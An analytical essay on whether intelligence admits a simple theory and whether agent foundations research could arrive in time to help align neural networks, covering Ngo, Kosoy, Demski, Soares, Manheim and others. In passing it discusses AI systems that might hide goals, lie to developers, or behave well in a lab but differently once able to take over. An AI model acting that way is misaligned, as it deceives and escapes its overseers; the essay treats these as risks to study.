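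The theory of optimal prediction has the best claim to being a theory of intelligence. Any optimal predictor must distinguish between pasts that lead to different futures, and the proof doesn't depend on the predictor being a transformer. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), researchers in computational mechanics and reinforcement learning arrived at this idea independently, which suggests that it comes from the problem of prediction rather than from one kind of program. In 2024, Shai and colleagues expected other architectures to show the same geometry, and cited an experiment that found it in recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one step at a time.

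Someone built a transformer by hand that perfectly solves the task with two random bits and a third that depends on them, but a linear probe can't recover the correct beliefs from it. So transformers don't have to store their beliefs linearly to predict well, though gradient descent tends to make them do so. Gradient descent may also be the reason they keep separate beliefs about separate processes, but needing only 10 dimensions instead of 242 would help any mind with limited memory.

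Singular learning theory also has a general part and a part that depends on the particular system. Watanabe's formula applies to a wide class of statistical models, so it would hold for a Bayesian learner that wasn't a neural network. But λ depends on the architecture and the data, so the fact that a transformer learns phrases before induction is little evidence that another kind of mind would learn them in that order. The law about sharpness is narrower because it is specific to gradient descent. A system that learned by writing and testing programs would have no sharpness to measure. Supporters of learning mechanics expect their theory to break down for small or handcrafted networks.

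The evidence from similar solutions also has a problem. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no single learning method works well on arbitrary data, so neural networks must succeed because of something in the data that people give them. Photographs and sentences, for example, both have parts within parts. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* concludes that people who study networks may ultimately be studying the structure of data, which for language models is the structure of what humans have written.

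A theory of minds that is independent of the world they live in may not be achievable. A theory of how any efficient learner responds to structure that is common in our world would still cover many minds, including most that people are likely to build. Nobody has shown that such a theory exists, and testing it would require capable systems that learn in very different ways. Almost all of today's most capable systems are neural networks that learn by gradient descent, so researchers have little to compare them with.

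The largest gap in these theories is their treatment of goals, because so far they deal mostly with prediction. Reinforcement learning, which companies use to train agents, is also harder to analyse, because the data a system sees change as its behaviour changes. AISI asks whether training has distinct phases in which a network acquires different internal objectives, or none, and whether anyone could detect when the change happens. It says it knows of no earlier work on this.

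## Is intelligence the kind of thing that has a simple theory?

Momentum is mass times velocity, whether the object is a snooker ball or a planet, and a physicist can calculate it without knowing what the object is made of. Biologists have no comparably simple equation for evolutionary fitness, which is roughly how many descendants an organism is likely to leave. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, so it is useful only where there are malarial mosquitoes. To calculate an organism's fitness from simpler traits, you would have to describe nearly everything about its body, its genes and its surroundings.

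In 2018, Ngo was still sceptical of agent foundations, and he used this contrast to explain why. He used the name "realism about rationality" for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than fitness, in that a simple and powerful theory describes it. People who hold this view also tend to expect there to be one ideal decision theory, and to think contradictory preferences are bad even for someone who never loses anything by having them. Ngo didn't claim that all these ideas were false. He thought mathematics had a good record of describing the world, but he expected it to do worse than usual on intelligent thought, because human brains, animal brains and neural networks are all so messy.

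A realist can argue that human brains, however messy, handle many kinds of problems they didn't evolve to solve, which suggests that intelligence involves something general. Ngo answered that animals can also thrive in habitats their ancestors never saw, and nobody concludes from this that fitness has a short equation. His answer seems right, because although generality needs an explanation, that explanation might be long.

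### Simple theories of messy things

Kosoy replied that Ngo had confused a theory of minds with a description of one mind. We don't expect a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, but we do expect a fairly simple theory of planets, which would tell us what shapes of continent are possible and which are likely. Africa is one arbitrary continent among many, and the human brain is likewise one arbitrary mind, full of evolutionary accidents. Even fitness fits this pattern, since biologists have a mathematical theory of evolution but can't calculate the fitness of a particular beetle.

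This defeats the simplest version of Ngo's argument, because messy examples don't rule out a simple theory. Kosoy also gave a reason to expect one. Rationality concerns how to form correct beliefs, including beliefs about physics, so in a sense it is more fundamental than physics, and fundamental things tend to have simple theories. Ngo wasn't persuaded, replying that we can use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses even though mathematics is much more complicated than the game.

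He also doubted that such an abstract theory would be much use to someone trying to make an AI safe, because it might only predict things they could have guessed. A general theory of evolution can predict that species evolve faster when there are predators. The equivalent theory of intelligence might predict that agents achieve less when other agents oppose them, or that they do better in new environments if they have more computing power.

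Kosoy thought birds and beetles were the wrong comparison, because people who build AI aren't adjusting an animal that already exists. She preferred to compare AI to cars. Engineers rely on mechanics, chemistry and thermodynamics to build a car, especially if they want to prevent explosions too rare to show up in testing. Her best example was cryptography. In the 1960s a sceptic could have called it a hopelessly messy subject, since Shannon's theory of secrecy ignored how much computing power a codebreaker has. Today cryptographers can show that many protocols are secure as long as a few conjectures are true. They haven't proved the conjectures, but they have a lot of evidence for some of them.

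Cryptography shows that a useful theory can arrive late in a messy subject. But cryptographers can choose designs to which their proofs apply, and nobody chooses a neural network's weights that way. A similar theory of intelligence would therefore help most with an AI that engineers had designed to fit it. In Rice and Manheim's notation, this would establish ∃x P(x), that some AI has property P, but bring us little closer to ∀x P(x), that every AI has it.

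Another commenter challenged Kosoy with an example from computing, suggesting that if algorithms don't get simpler as they get better, minds may not either. The school method of multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with n rows, takes about n³ steps. Mathematicians have found faster but more complicated methods, one that takes about n^2.8 steps and others that take about n^2.4. For tables with 1,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the three figures are a billion steps, 250 million and 16 million.

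Kosoy answered that two possibilities are likely. There may be a best method, or a series of methods that get arbitrarily close to the best speed, simple enough for mathematicians to find and understand. Or the methods may keep getting more complicated without end, which mathematicians could hope to prove. Either way, she said, there should be a theory that defines intelligence and predicts how it depends on an algorithm's length and running time. This answer is reasonable but concedes a lot. If the second possibility holds for minds, safety researchers would learn from the theory that highly capable minds are complicated, but they would still have to examine each one to find out its goals.

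### Does the research depend on realism?

Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, thought Ngo had misidentified what people at MIRI believed. He said his own position was closer to "rationality is like fitness", and that evolutionary biologists find fitness an important subject without worrying much about how real it is. He compared MIRI to someone telling biologists before Darwin that they should want to invent the theory of evolution, because animals have so much in common and somebody should explain why. In 2018, an agent foundations researcher had already commented that there was no true rationality or true decision theory in the world. The researcher worked on the subject because they were confused about whatever people use those words to describe, and thought AI safety looked fairly hopeless until somebody cleared that up.

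The safety researcher Rohin Shah asked what anyone could do with a theory like that. He argued that people build complicated things in layers, and that each layer has to be extremely reliable before the people working on the next one can forget about it. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python never has to think about how the machine adds. Theories in physics are reliable enough to build on in this way, and satellite navigation wouldn't work without relativity. Shah struggled to think of anything in ordinary life that depends on a theory of what makes particular organisms fit. If rationality is like fitness, he expected theories of rationality to be about as precise as theories of why the Industrial Revolution started in England. Rice and Manheim raise the same concern when they judge a theory's precision by whether people can build at least two further levels of reasoning on it.

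Demski replied that biologists have built on fitness. Kin selection, the theory of why animals make sacrifices for their relatives, depends on it. He also thought you could be confident in a system without being able to predict it precisely. People who work on computer security usually don't have an exact model of the attacker. To show that a system is secure, they look for an argument that relies on few assumptions, each very likely to be true.

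Demski is right that deconfusion doesn't require realism. You can want clearer concepts of goals and beliefs without expecting them to obey anything like Newton's laws. But a foundational understanding is also supposed to let us predict how unfamiliar systems will behave, and Shah's doubts apply to that goal.

In 2020 Ngo agreed that he had mixed up two questions. One is how lawlike intelligence is. People worked out how voltage, current and resistance are related before they knew what electricity was, and there might be similar laws of intelligence. The other is whether the concept of intelligence still makes sense when intelligence is unlimited. Fitness makes sense as a concept, but "perfect fitness" doesn't, and it's hard to see what we could learn about real organisms by imagining one that never dies and has infinitely many children. Ngo suspected that perfect rationality has the same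 problem, and that MIRI was mostly studying intelligence in the unlimited case, where the concept stops making sense.

Demski partly agreed, but he objected to Ngo classing logical induction as a theory of perfect rationality. He said it was meant to describe reasoners with limited computing power, and that it defines rationality by how a reasoner improves rather than by an ideal it approaches. He saw agent foundations as an attempt to make the perfect reasoner of classical decision theory more realistic.

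The mathematics of ideal agents gives some support to both Ngo and Demski. The bad priors that Leike and Hutter found for AIXI support Ngo's view, because they make the ranking of the most intelligent agent depend on an arbitrary choice of machine. Logical induction supports Demski's view, since researchers started from an incoherent ideal and arrived at a condition that a program can satisfy. But that program is far too slow to run, so they haven't brought the ideal very close to practice.

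### One ability or many?

Ngo, despite his doubts, assumes that intelligence is one thing. Robin Hanson, an economist who debated the future of AI with Yudkowsky in 2008, uses the word to mean average performance across many mental tasks. He expected AI to improve as people gave it more useful knowledge and tools, not because somebody found the right general design. If he is right, a theory of intelligence might be like a theory of being good at business. Some people are better at business than others, but their success depends on pricing, hiring, timing and many other things.

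Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff wrote common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, one fact at a time. But the systems that now translate, write programs and pass exams learned to do all of this mostly through one kind of training, without anyone writing a separate module for each skill. This is the best evidence against the idea that progress would come from people adding one tool after another.

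Pluralists, who think intelligence consists of many different abilities, can accept this and still say that simple training produces a complicated result. A network may have learned thousands of separate tricks that share nothing except the procedure that produced them. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Legg and Hutter drew on research into this pattern for their measure of intelligence. But human brains have a great deal in common, so a correlation among people doesn't establish that other minds have a single general ability.

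Pluralists can also point to how uneven AI systems are. One of Ngo's readers argued in 2026 that the well-known graphs of AI progress mostly show AI getting better at what it is already good at. If solar panels were becoming more efficient, the reader said, you could expect them to produce more energy, but you would learn nothing about what else they might be good for. The reader cited an article that attributes the unevenness to the unusual amount of feedback a system can learn from in programming. If that explanation is correct, it helps the other side, because "systems get good at whatever gives them plenty of feedback" is a quite simple general law about learners.

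### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen, when performance is averaged over all possible worlds. This result, called the no-free-lunch theorem, seems to rule out general intelligence.

Suppose it has been dry for three days and you have to forecast the next two, for which there are four possibilities. The middle columns of this table show how many days each forecast gets right in each case, and the last two show the average.

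| Forecast | Dry, dry | Dry, wet | Wet, dry | Wet, wet | All cases equally likely | Weather tends to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, dry | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.48 |
| Wet, dry | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Wet, wet | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.52 |

If the four cases are equally likely, every forecast gets one day right on average, and knowing about the three dry days doesn't help. Predicting more dry days works no better than predicting rain. This is true for any forecasting method, no matter how many days you have seen.

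In the last column, each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before, and the first forecaster gets nearly three times as many days right as the third. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because it averages over all possible worlds with equal weight, and in this world some sequences are more likely than others.

Our world has patterns too, and the theorem's average is an odd one to care about because it covers all possible worlds, hardly any of which have patterns. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of 0s and 1s of a given length can be written as a program more than ten bits shorter than the string, so an average over all strings is very nearly an average over noise. A theory of intelligence doesn't need to cover creatures that live in noise, because noise has no patterns for them to learn.

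The theorem does mean that a theory of intelligence must include some assumption about the world. Legg and Hutter's preference for simple worlds is one such assumption.

It also suggests that more general systems need more resources. *Orthogonality is expensive* reports Beren Millidge's argument that a system able to pursue any goal equally well would need a prohibitive amount. An agent with a narrower purpose can ignore whatever doesn't affect its reward and take shortcuts that work only for its own kind of problem. Real systems would then fall somewhere between specialist and generalist. How steeply resource needs rise with generality would help determine whether we end up with one general AI or many specialised ones, but the theorem alone doesn't establish how steep that rise is. It does make Hanson's pluralism and Ngo's realism look less opposed, because a simple law could describe the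 rise even if most minds turned out to be specialists.

### The success of scale

*The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, is probably the argument that AI engineers would find most convincing. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI and found that researchers repeatedly built their knowledge of a subject into programs. This was satisfying and helped for a while, but then somebody overtook them with a more general method and a lot more computing power. In chess, programs that relied on massive search beat programs full of human chess knowledge, and the same thing happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build only the methods that let a machine discover that complexity for itself.

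A commenter on LessWrong called this a special case of a more general mistake, assuming that people can make the inner workings of intelligence mostly legible. On this view, the world produces exceptions faster than anyone can write rules for them, so a theorist will end up with beautiful work on something that doesn't matter.

Sutton's history is hard to dispute, but it is about how to build AI systems. The researchers whose methods lost had tried to put their own understanding into the machine. A theorist who wants to explain what a trained network does, or to work out which training would be dangerous, doesn't need to outperform the network. The methods that won, search and learning, are also simple and general, and learning theorists study them. Scaling laws are short formulas that describe what happens when engineers follow Sutton's advice to use general methods with more computation.

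Still, Sutton's lesson weakens the hope that finding a simple algorithm for intelligence would also explain it. *What makes a theory of intelligence useful* describes the temptation to look for a core algorithm, ideally one that would fit on half a page of a textbook. Engineers arguably have something like that already. You can write down gradient descent and the objective of predicting the next word in a few lines, and with enough data and hardware you get a system that can hold a conversation. Yet nobody can work out from those lines what goals such a system will have or when it will lie. A simple recipe for intelligence is therefore different from a simple theory of it, and the success of scale suggests that people can have the recipe for years without the theory.

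### Things no theory could predict

Others argue that a theory of intelligence is impossible in principle. They usually start from Turing's proof that no program can determine whether every program will eventually stop. The proof extends easily to safety. For any program, we can imagine an AI that runs it and releases a poison gas if it ever stops. If we had a method for determining whether any given AI would ever do harm, we could use it to find out whether the program stops, so no such method can exist.

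This limits our ability to predict particular systems, but it leaves plenty of room for a theory of them. The limit is itself a theorem of computability theory, which is compact and powerful. Weather is a more familiar example. Physicists have known the equations for moving air since the nineteenth century, but detailed forecasts are of little use after a couple of weeks, because tiny errors in measuring today's weather keep growing. We still have a theory of the atmosphere, and it explains why the forecasts fail.

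The proof also covers all programs at once, including deliberately awkward ones, so it doesn't prevent an engineer from writing a particular program and proving it safe. But it does rule out the strongest form of foundational understanding, which would give exact predictions about every possible system. Researchers could still hope to find bounds and probabilities, or to predict the behaviour of some large class of systems.

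Real computers have finite memory, so in principle you could settle the matter by running one until it repeats a state. But a machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, so in practice the limit that matters is computing time. Many learning and planning problems are NP-hard, including some of the bandit problems that Kosoy and Pathak studied, but these results concern the worst case. Airline timetabling is also NP-hard, yet airlines publish timetables every season because the problems they face aren't the hardest possible cases and their solutions don't have to be perfect.

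I take intractability more seriously than undecidability, though, because it changes what a theory has to be about. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* argues that theoretical agents went wrong when theorists gave them too much computing power and let them read each other's code, whereas a real agent has limited time to choose an action. An agent with limited time needs shortcuts. If good shortcuts vary a lot from one environment to another, a theory of real intelligence may turn out to be mostly a catalogue of them. If a few kinds work nearly everywhere, the theory could still be simple. Nobody knows which is true. One of the few pieces of evidence is the finding that transformers keep separate beliefs about separate processes.

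### Did physics look simple before Newton?

A reader commented on Ngo's retrospective that intelligence was too complicated for a theory like those of physics. The reader thought any theory would depend on absurd simplifications, and that even studying human intelligence more closely seemed more relevant.

A commenter in the same thread asked whether the reader would have said this about physics before Newton, life before Darwin, mathematical reasoning before Turing, or rational choice before Pascal, Fermat and von Neumann. The last name on the list was Adam Smith. The commenter argued that the greatest theories are so elegant that hardly anyone could have imagined beforehand that so little could explain so much of the world. This makes it very hard to tell a messy subject from one that only seems messy because you don't understand it.

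Something that looks complicated can still have a short description. The first billion digits of π look random and pass the usual statistical tests, but a short program prints them all. Gregory Chaitin proved that for any consistent set of axioms, there is a length beyond which the axioms can't prove that a particular string has no shorter description. If we generally can't prove this about a string of digits, we are unlikely to prove that intelligence has no simple theory. A sceptic can cite only the fact that nobody has found one so far, but people also went a long time without a simple theory of motion before Newton.

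However, the list is poor evidence that a theory of intelligence exists, because it includes only subjects in which a great theory arrived. In 1900, you could have asked the same rhetorical question about what makes people happy or why empires fall, and neither subject has such a theory today. The reply itself conceded that some fields haven't produced this kind of theory. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman went further in an essay carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2012), arguing that no laws determine in advance how life, the economy, law or culture will evolve. Turing's machine made the mainframe computer possible, and the mainframe made the personal computer possible, but none of them caused the next. The AI systems that companies build are part of this history, so a theory of minds in general might be little help in predicting which minds we will get.

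Protein folding is a more worrying example for theorists because it belongs to the hard sciences. Scientists have known the underlying physics for about a century. A compact rule for working out a protein's shape from that physics was in great demand, and very able people spent decades looking for one. Accurate shapes for most proteins finally came from AlphaFold, a neural network that DeepMind trained on known structures, which predicts shapes well but doesn't provide a compact rule.

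Some of the successes on the list are also less impressive than they seem. Adam Smith's insight hasn't let economists predict recessions. A reviewer for the American Mathematical Society thought later generations might count von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on games among the major scientific achievements of the half-century. But another of Ngo's readers finds Thomas Schelling's work on conflict more fruitful today, although Schelling used almost none of the book's formal methods and saw himself as a practitioner. Even thermodynamics, a common example of a simple theory with a deeper one beneath it, depends on a choice about which arrangements of molecules to treat as the same.

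Someone also objected in 2026 that Aristotle's physics was mostly right about how things fall through air and water near the Earth's surface. This suggests that people can find decent approximate laws long before someone like Newton finds more general ones, but may not be able to tell how narrowly their laws apply. Theorists of deep learning could be in that position now.

Another reader made the simpler point that nobody has seriously tried to find a theory of intelligence. Only MIRI and various academics have come close to looking for one in the style of physics, and far more people have worked on making deep learning run better. This is true of the mathematics of agents, but less true if you count the psychologists who have been measuring intelligence for over a century, or the researchers who followed McCarthy's conjecture that people could describe every feature of it precisely. They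 had plenty of time and talent and didn't find a theory either, though they had only humans, animals and some programs that weren't very intelligent to study.

I think there are probably simple laws for parts of intelligence. The results on prediction and world models already look like laws, but nothing comparable exists for goals. A system's goals may depend on its whole training and surroundings, much as an animal's fitness depends on its surroundings. If so, simple laws would leave out goals, which are what safety researchers most need to know about.

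### What each view would have researchers do

In 2018 one of Ngo's commenters defended realism as a way of working, whether or not it was true. The commenter imagined two groups studying the planets centuries ago. One insists that planets must follow a simple mathematical rule, and picks the circle. The other says that nature is complicated and there will always be exceptions. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors will discover the real orbits, while the second has no reason to do anything. Ngo replied that this works for planets, but that if the groups were studying happiness or successful start-ups, the second could make steady progress by running experiments, while the first might spend years on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications.

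Whether someone is a realist or a pluralist about intelligence affects how they test AI systems and try to make them safe. A realist will look for one scale on which to compare all AI systems, and will treat failure at a simple task as a sign that a system isn't very intelligent yet. A pluralist will want a separate test for each use, and will take the same failure to show only that the system is bad at that task. Realists tend to worry about a single system that surpasses people at everything, so they look for a solution to alignment that would work at any level of ability. Pluralists expect a system that writes computer viruses to pose different dangers from one that gives medical advice, and would rather have separate safeguards for each.

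If pluralists are wrong, the safeguards may all fail together when a system learns to do something nobody had a test for. Realists, if they are wrong, may spend years proving theorems about agents that will never exist, leaving less attention for the systems people actually use. Companies already have commercial reasons to test their products one use at a time, so the realist approach is the one that is underfunded.

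## Can the work be finished in time, and would it help?

Even if intelligence has a theory simple enough for people to find, they would have to find it before companies build AI that nobody can correct, and nobody knows how long the search would take. Pascal and Fermat worked out how to reason about games of chance in 1654, 290 years before von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theory of expected utility in 1944. If a theory of intelligence takes anything like that long, it will come too late on almost anyone's forecast.

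### Years or decades

Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to start this research, has said that too little time remains for it to have much effect. MIRI's leaders had reached a similar view by the time they began campaigning for an international halt. It makes little difference to this objection whether superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 2028 or 2040 if the theory would take longer still.

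David Manheim called this conclusion premature in a 2023 defence of mathematical safety research. He agreed that such research was unlikely to make AI safe within a few years, and that it would be foolish to neglect work that might. But he didn't think anyone could be sure that only a few years were left. Technical progress might slow down, and if it didn't, governments might step in, which would also give theorists more time.

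He also thought people had longer to develop a theory than many assumed, because making human-level AI safe is a different problem from making superintelligence safe. Regulation, human supervision and prosaic alignment might keep human-level systems under control for a decade or, optimistically, two. He didn't expect these measures to control far more capable systems, so people would need something better by the end of that period.

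The argument is weakest on the length of that period, which Manheim took from people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself. That is reasonable when arguing with them, but it won't persuade someone who expects human-level systems to design their successors within months. Manheim and MIRI both hope that governments might provide extra years, so they disagree less than they seem to. They differ mostly over whether to keep funding theory in the meantime.

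Some theorists want to slow AI down because time is short. According to *We are confused about agency*, people in the research culture that grew up around MIRI often use the phrase in its title to argue for delaying AI until mathematicians have done certain work, particularly on learning and decision theory. One of Ngo's readers regretted for a similar reason that language models had come so early. The reader thought that if they had come later, people would still have got the economic benefits, and theorists would have had more "serial research time". Because each result can build on the one before, a field can't make up for lost serial time just by hiring more people.

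Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise a conference for theoretical alignment research, thinks superintelligence could plausibly arrive by the end of this decade. He still considers mathematical research programmes neglected, tractable and important, though he admits that in many possible futures they come too late or never produce results, while prosaic alignment succeeds.

This position makes sense if an extra researcher does much more good working on theory than elsewhere. Suppose a theory has only a 10% chance of arriving in time to matter, but an extra theorist adds 20 times as much to a field of a few dozen people as an extra experimenter adds to a much larger one. Hiring the theorist then does twice as much good in expectation. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a field can be small because its problems are too hard for anyone to solve. Manheim made the firmer argument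 that many people who could contribute to the mathematics would not be as good at experiments on neural networks, so moving them to that work would gain less than it seems.

Short timelines also count against other kinds of safety research. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that researchers have done perhaps 10–20% of the work needed for alignment overall, and that they are not on track to finish in time. So someone who rejects theory because it will be late has to show that the alternatives won't be late too. However, half-finished experimental work may still make this year's systems somewhat safer, whereas a half-finished theory might be useless.

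In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov rejects the general objection. One reason to agree with him is that AI systems may take over much of the research. If they do, people with a partial theory can give those systems well-posed questions instead of relying on them to choose good ones. How much this helps depends on how good the systems are at theory.

### Would it apply to neural networks?

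A theory could arrive in time and still be useless for the systems that companies have built. In a 2026 comment, an early contributor to agent foundations called it "only" an extremely fun field, with little connection to the AI now being built. He added that the paper on FairBot cites him for its main result. This identifies him as Vladimir Slepnev, because *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* credits Slepnev's unpublished draft with the first proof that two FairBots cooperate. He loves the work and leaves it to others to decide whether it deserves money or prestige.

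His opinion deserves attention because he had good reason to promote his own field. But he was talking about the current mathematics, and Ngo hopes that a better theory could help align neural networks even if nobody used it to build them. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that physicists developed long before transformers existed, is a small example. Researchers used it to find belief states inside transformers.

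Adam Shai, who worked on that experiment, thinks people who disagree with mainstream safety research have to show that they can do better. He warns that it is easy to fool yourself with philosophically beautiful ideas. Turning an idea into a model or an experiment persuades other people and is also one of the main ways to find out whether you are wrong.

Agent foundations has few such experiments. In one online exchange, a researcher said they wanted to understand what agency is and make testable predictions about current and near-future AI, rather than describe idealised superintelligent systems. A critic replied that they would like to see such predictions. The critic compared the field's method to string theory, in which physicists try to understand ordinary particles by reasoning about extreme energies. They said that years of failure to connect ideal agents with real systems had made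 them doubt that the two were related.

A commenter on Manheim's essay defended the field by saying that theorists study ideal agents mainly because the mathematics for realistic ones doesn't exist yet, and that the field's real subjects include animals, markets, large organisations and language models. That may well be true, but the field's relevance then depends on mathematics that still has to be developed.

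A mathematician who works on other parts of AI safety suggested a better reason to expect the theory to become relevant. He imagined alignment problems arriving in waves, beginning with how to stop language models from saying offensive things. Human intuition can deal with the early waves but may fail on later ones, as it did when physicists began to study very small things and had to rely on abstract mathematics. More capable systems might also be closer to ideal agents, so the theory would fit them better than it fits today's systems.

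Whether AI gets closer to the ideal as it improves probably depends on which part of the ideal you mean. Richens and colleagues proved that agents that succeed at longer sequences of tasks must have learned more accurate models of their world. Nobody has proved that more capable agents must have the complete, consistent preferences of classical decision theory. The mathematician's argument is therefore better supported for a system's beliefs than for its goals.

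Foundational work can also help by identifying problems before anyone can study them in a real system, and Manheim claimed that it had often done so. When readers asked for examples, he said that much of interpretability addresses an old worry about AI systems deceiving people. He also linked research on goal misgeneralisation to earlier work on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim for it. One reader objected that the early work on both topics wasn't mathematical. Manheim was happy to call it "foundational conceptual research" instead, but this weakens his case a little, since he had been defending mathematics. His examples are good evidence that clear concepts helped, but they provide little evidence about theorems.

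Researchers also disagree about what the theory should describe. One agent foundations researcher argued that interpretability, singular learning theory and neuroscience describe minds in terms that leave out what thoughts are about, much as someone could study a calculator's transistors for years without learning arithmetic. Another researcher replied that if people don't understand the lower level, a clever enough AI could exploit it in ways they wouldn't foresee. The first researcher thought people couldn't stop such an AI anyway, and that the only hope was to understand goals well enough to build an AI that wouldn't want to exploit anything.

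If the first researcher is right, most of today's progress on trained networks won't lead to the theory that alignment needs. But the transistor comparison assumes we already know arithmetic. Nobody has the equivalent higher-level description of minds yet, and studying what networks do at the lower level may be a good way to look for it.

### Would it make AI more powerful first?

Any theory that helps people align neural networks will probably interest people who want to make them more powerful. Nate Soares, whose case for theory inspired much of this research, came to think that people would use such a theory to make networks more powerful before they used it to align them. He explained why in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023).

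Soares expects that if we could see in detail how a language model works, we would find a horrifying mess of hacks and coincidences. Researchers would have to untangle that mess to build an AI that reliably pursues a chosen goal. Untangling it would also make the AI faster and more accurate, because the mess makes it inefficient and prone to error. He guesses that this work would produce big gains in capabilities before it produced big gains in alignment, because it is easier to notice that a system is doing something stupid than to work out what it is aiming for.

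For example, suppose researchers discover that a model does long division using forty unreliable tricks. An engineer could give it a reliable method within a week, but finding out whether the model would lie to its developers might require understanding most of the rest of it.

If people can use each new insight to build a stronger system that also needs aligning, alignment research will always be catching up. Soares no longer thinks people can finish alignment before AI becomes too powerful, unless they make an unusually impressive theoretical breakthrough. He would like AI to become a science again, but only if people can stop that science from causing a catastrophe before it makes AI safe. He would rather people stopped building more powerful AI and pursued other routes to a good future, such as copying human minds into computers.

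Soares's argument about the order is plausible, but he calls it a guess and gives no examples. In 2026, several readers of Ngo's history gave some when they pointed out that the conceptual progress Ngo praises has the same problem. One argued that scientific insights apply more widely than feats of engineering, so they should advance capabilities more. This reader cited Legg and Hutter's work, which arguably helped people understand what AGI would be. Another suggested that von Neumann and Morgenstern had helped make "reward" a meaningful concept, and so may have sped up reinforcement learning.

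These examples aren't decisive. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, but companies didn't derive their systems from a theorem about AIXI. His early work probably mattered more by making AGI seem like a sensible goal. That effect is hard to prevent, since even a warning about powerful AI can produce it.

Another reader asked Ngo for an insight from agent foundations that would help alignment but not capabilities, and wondered whether the plan was just to hope nobody misused it. Ngo concedes that this is still a gap in his case.

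Manheim had taken a more relaxed view in 2023, saying that this kind of research was among the safety work least relevant to capabilities. He was probably right about most of the research that existed then. But it is harmless because it is far removed from the systems companies build, and that distance also made Slepnev doubt that it could help align them. Theory close enough to those systems to be useful could also advance their capabilities.

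Researchers could look for results that are much more useful for making AI safe than for making it more powerful. If a theorist proved that a certain kind of training tends to produce systems with hidden goals, developers would know what to avoid, and few of them would learn how to build anything stronger. The Alignment Research Center's attempt to estimate tiny probabilities of catastrophe may be another example. Partly for this reason, Kosoy has left the theory of deep learning to others. But researchers can't always tell in advance what a result will be good for. They can keep their results secret, as MIRI did, but then other theorists can't build on them or find mistakes in them.

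A commenter on Soares's essay used the history of flight to question whether it makes sense to finish one kind of work first. In one popular retelling, the Wright brothers solved steering while their rivals fitted engines and crashed. The commenter replied that the brothers spent much of their effort making gliders fly better, and took their own measurements when they found that much of the published wing data was wrong. Once they had a good enough glider, they quickly worked out how to control it. If AI is similar, researchers may need capable systems before they can learn how to align them.

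Soares would agree that alignment gets easier to study once capable AI exists, but he thinks destroying the world also gets much easier. Glider pilots could practise close to the ground, whereas he thinks a theory of minds will have to work the first time it really matters.

He compares this to choosing a dictator. Before giving Bob power over a country, you could have him play dictator of a town and watch how he behaves. But Bob knows the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he'd do with an army. Similarly, an AI in a laboratory isn't in the situation it would face if it could take over. With a good theory of minds, researchers could try to predict how its thinking would change, but they would be relying on the theory in conditions where nobody had tested it.

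Newton's mechanics passed many tests and still fails near the speed of light. Before Einstein, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Soares suggests relying on the theory for as little as possible. Newton's equations are good enough to put a satellite into orbit, and by analogy a limited task might keep an AI within the range where people understand it. Researchers without a theory would have to make the same first attempt with less knowledge, so the possibility that a theory will fail is a reason to be modest about what it would achieve, but not a reason to do without one.

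### Can AI systems do the theory?

The objection about time would be much weaker if AI systems could do decades of theoretical work in a few months. They can already help with proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's proof about programs that cooperate, and GPT-6 Astra improved Kosoy and Pathak's bound on regret. In both cases, people had already defined the terms and knew what they wanted to prove.

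Language models seem to help less with more open questions. In March 2026, someone asked in *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* whether anyone was making a serious attempt. A colleague of David Lorell, who co-wrote *Natural Latents*, answered that Lorell tried to hand work to language models about once a day. The models were good at finding known facts and could sometimes combine a few of them into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. On anything novel they were "almost always useless", because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. Someone who had noticed no significant change in newer models, but hadn't tested them much, then asked whether they were any different. The colleague replied that AI had greatly sped up their coding but was otherwise still mostly a better search engine. According to another reply,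 the newer models were definitely better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but whether they could do more was an open question.

These reports come from very few people and will soon be out of date. But there is a reason definitions might be harder for AI systems than proofs. *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* contrasts mathematicians, whose axioms needn't correspond to anything real, with scientists, who want a theory that matches what they observe. People working on agent foundations have to find concepts that match reality before there is anything to prove.

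Turing's work needed both skills. He proved that no program can solve the halting problem, and a computer could check that proof. But nobody can prove that his imaginary machine captures what people mean by computation. Mathematicians accept that it does largely because other, very different-looking definitions of computation turned out to cover exactly the same functions. One of Ngo's readers suggested that this kind of agreement could allow some automation. For example, AI systems might propose many definitions of a goal and look for equivalent ones. The reader added that people would still have trouble recognising what the systems had found. Several definitions could also agree because they all make the same mistake.

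The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that people may be able to automate much of alignment research safely. His critics have concentrated on the difficulty of judging conceptual research. Carlsmith calls research conceptual if neither experiments nor formal proofs help much in judging it. Einstein's theory of relativity wasn't conceptual in this sense, because physicists could test it. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research resembles ordinary science, where people are fairly good at judging results and companies will pay to make AI good at producing them. He worries more about the part that resembles philosophy, but he is cautiously optimistic that people won't need major advances of that kind to build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best humans and is safe to use.

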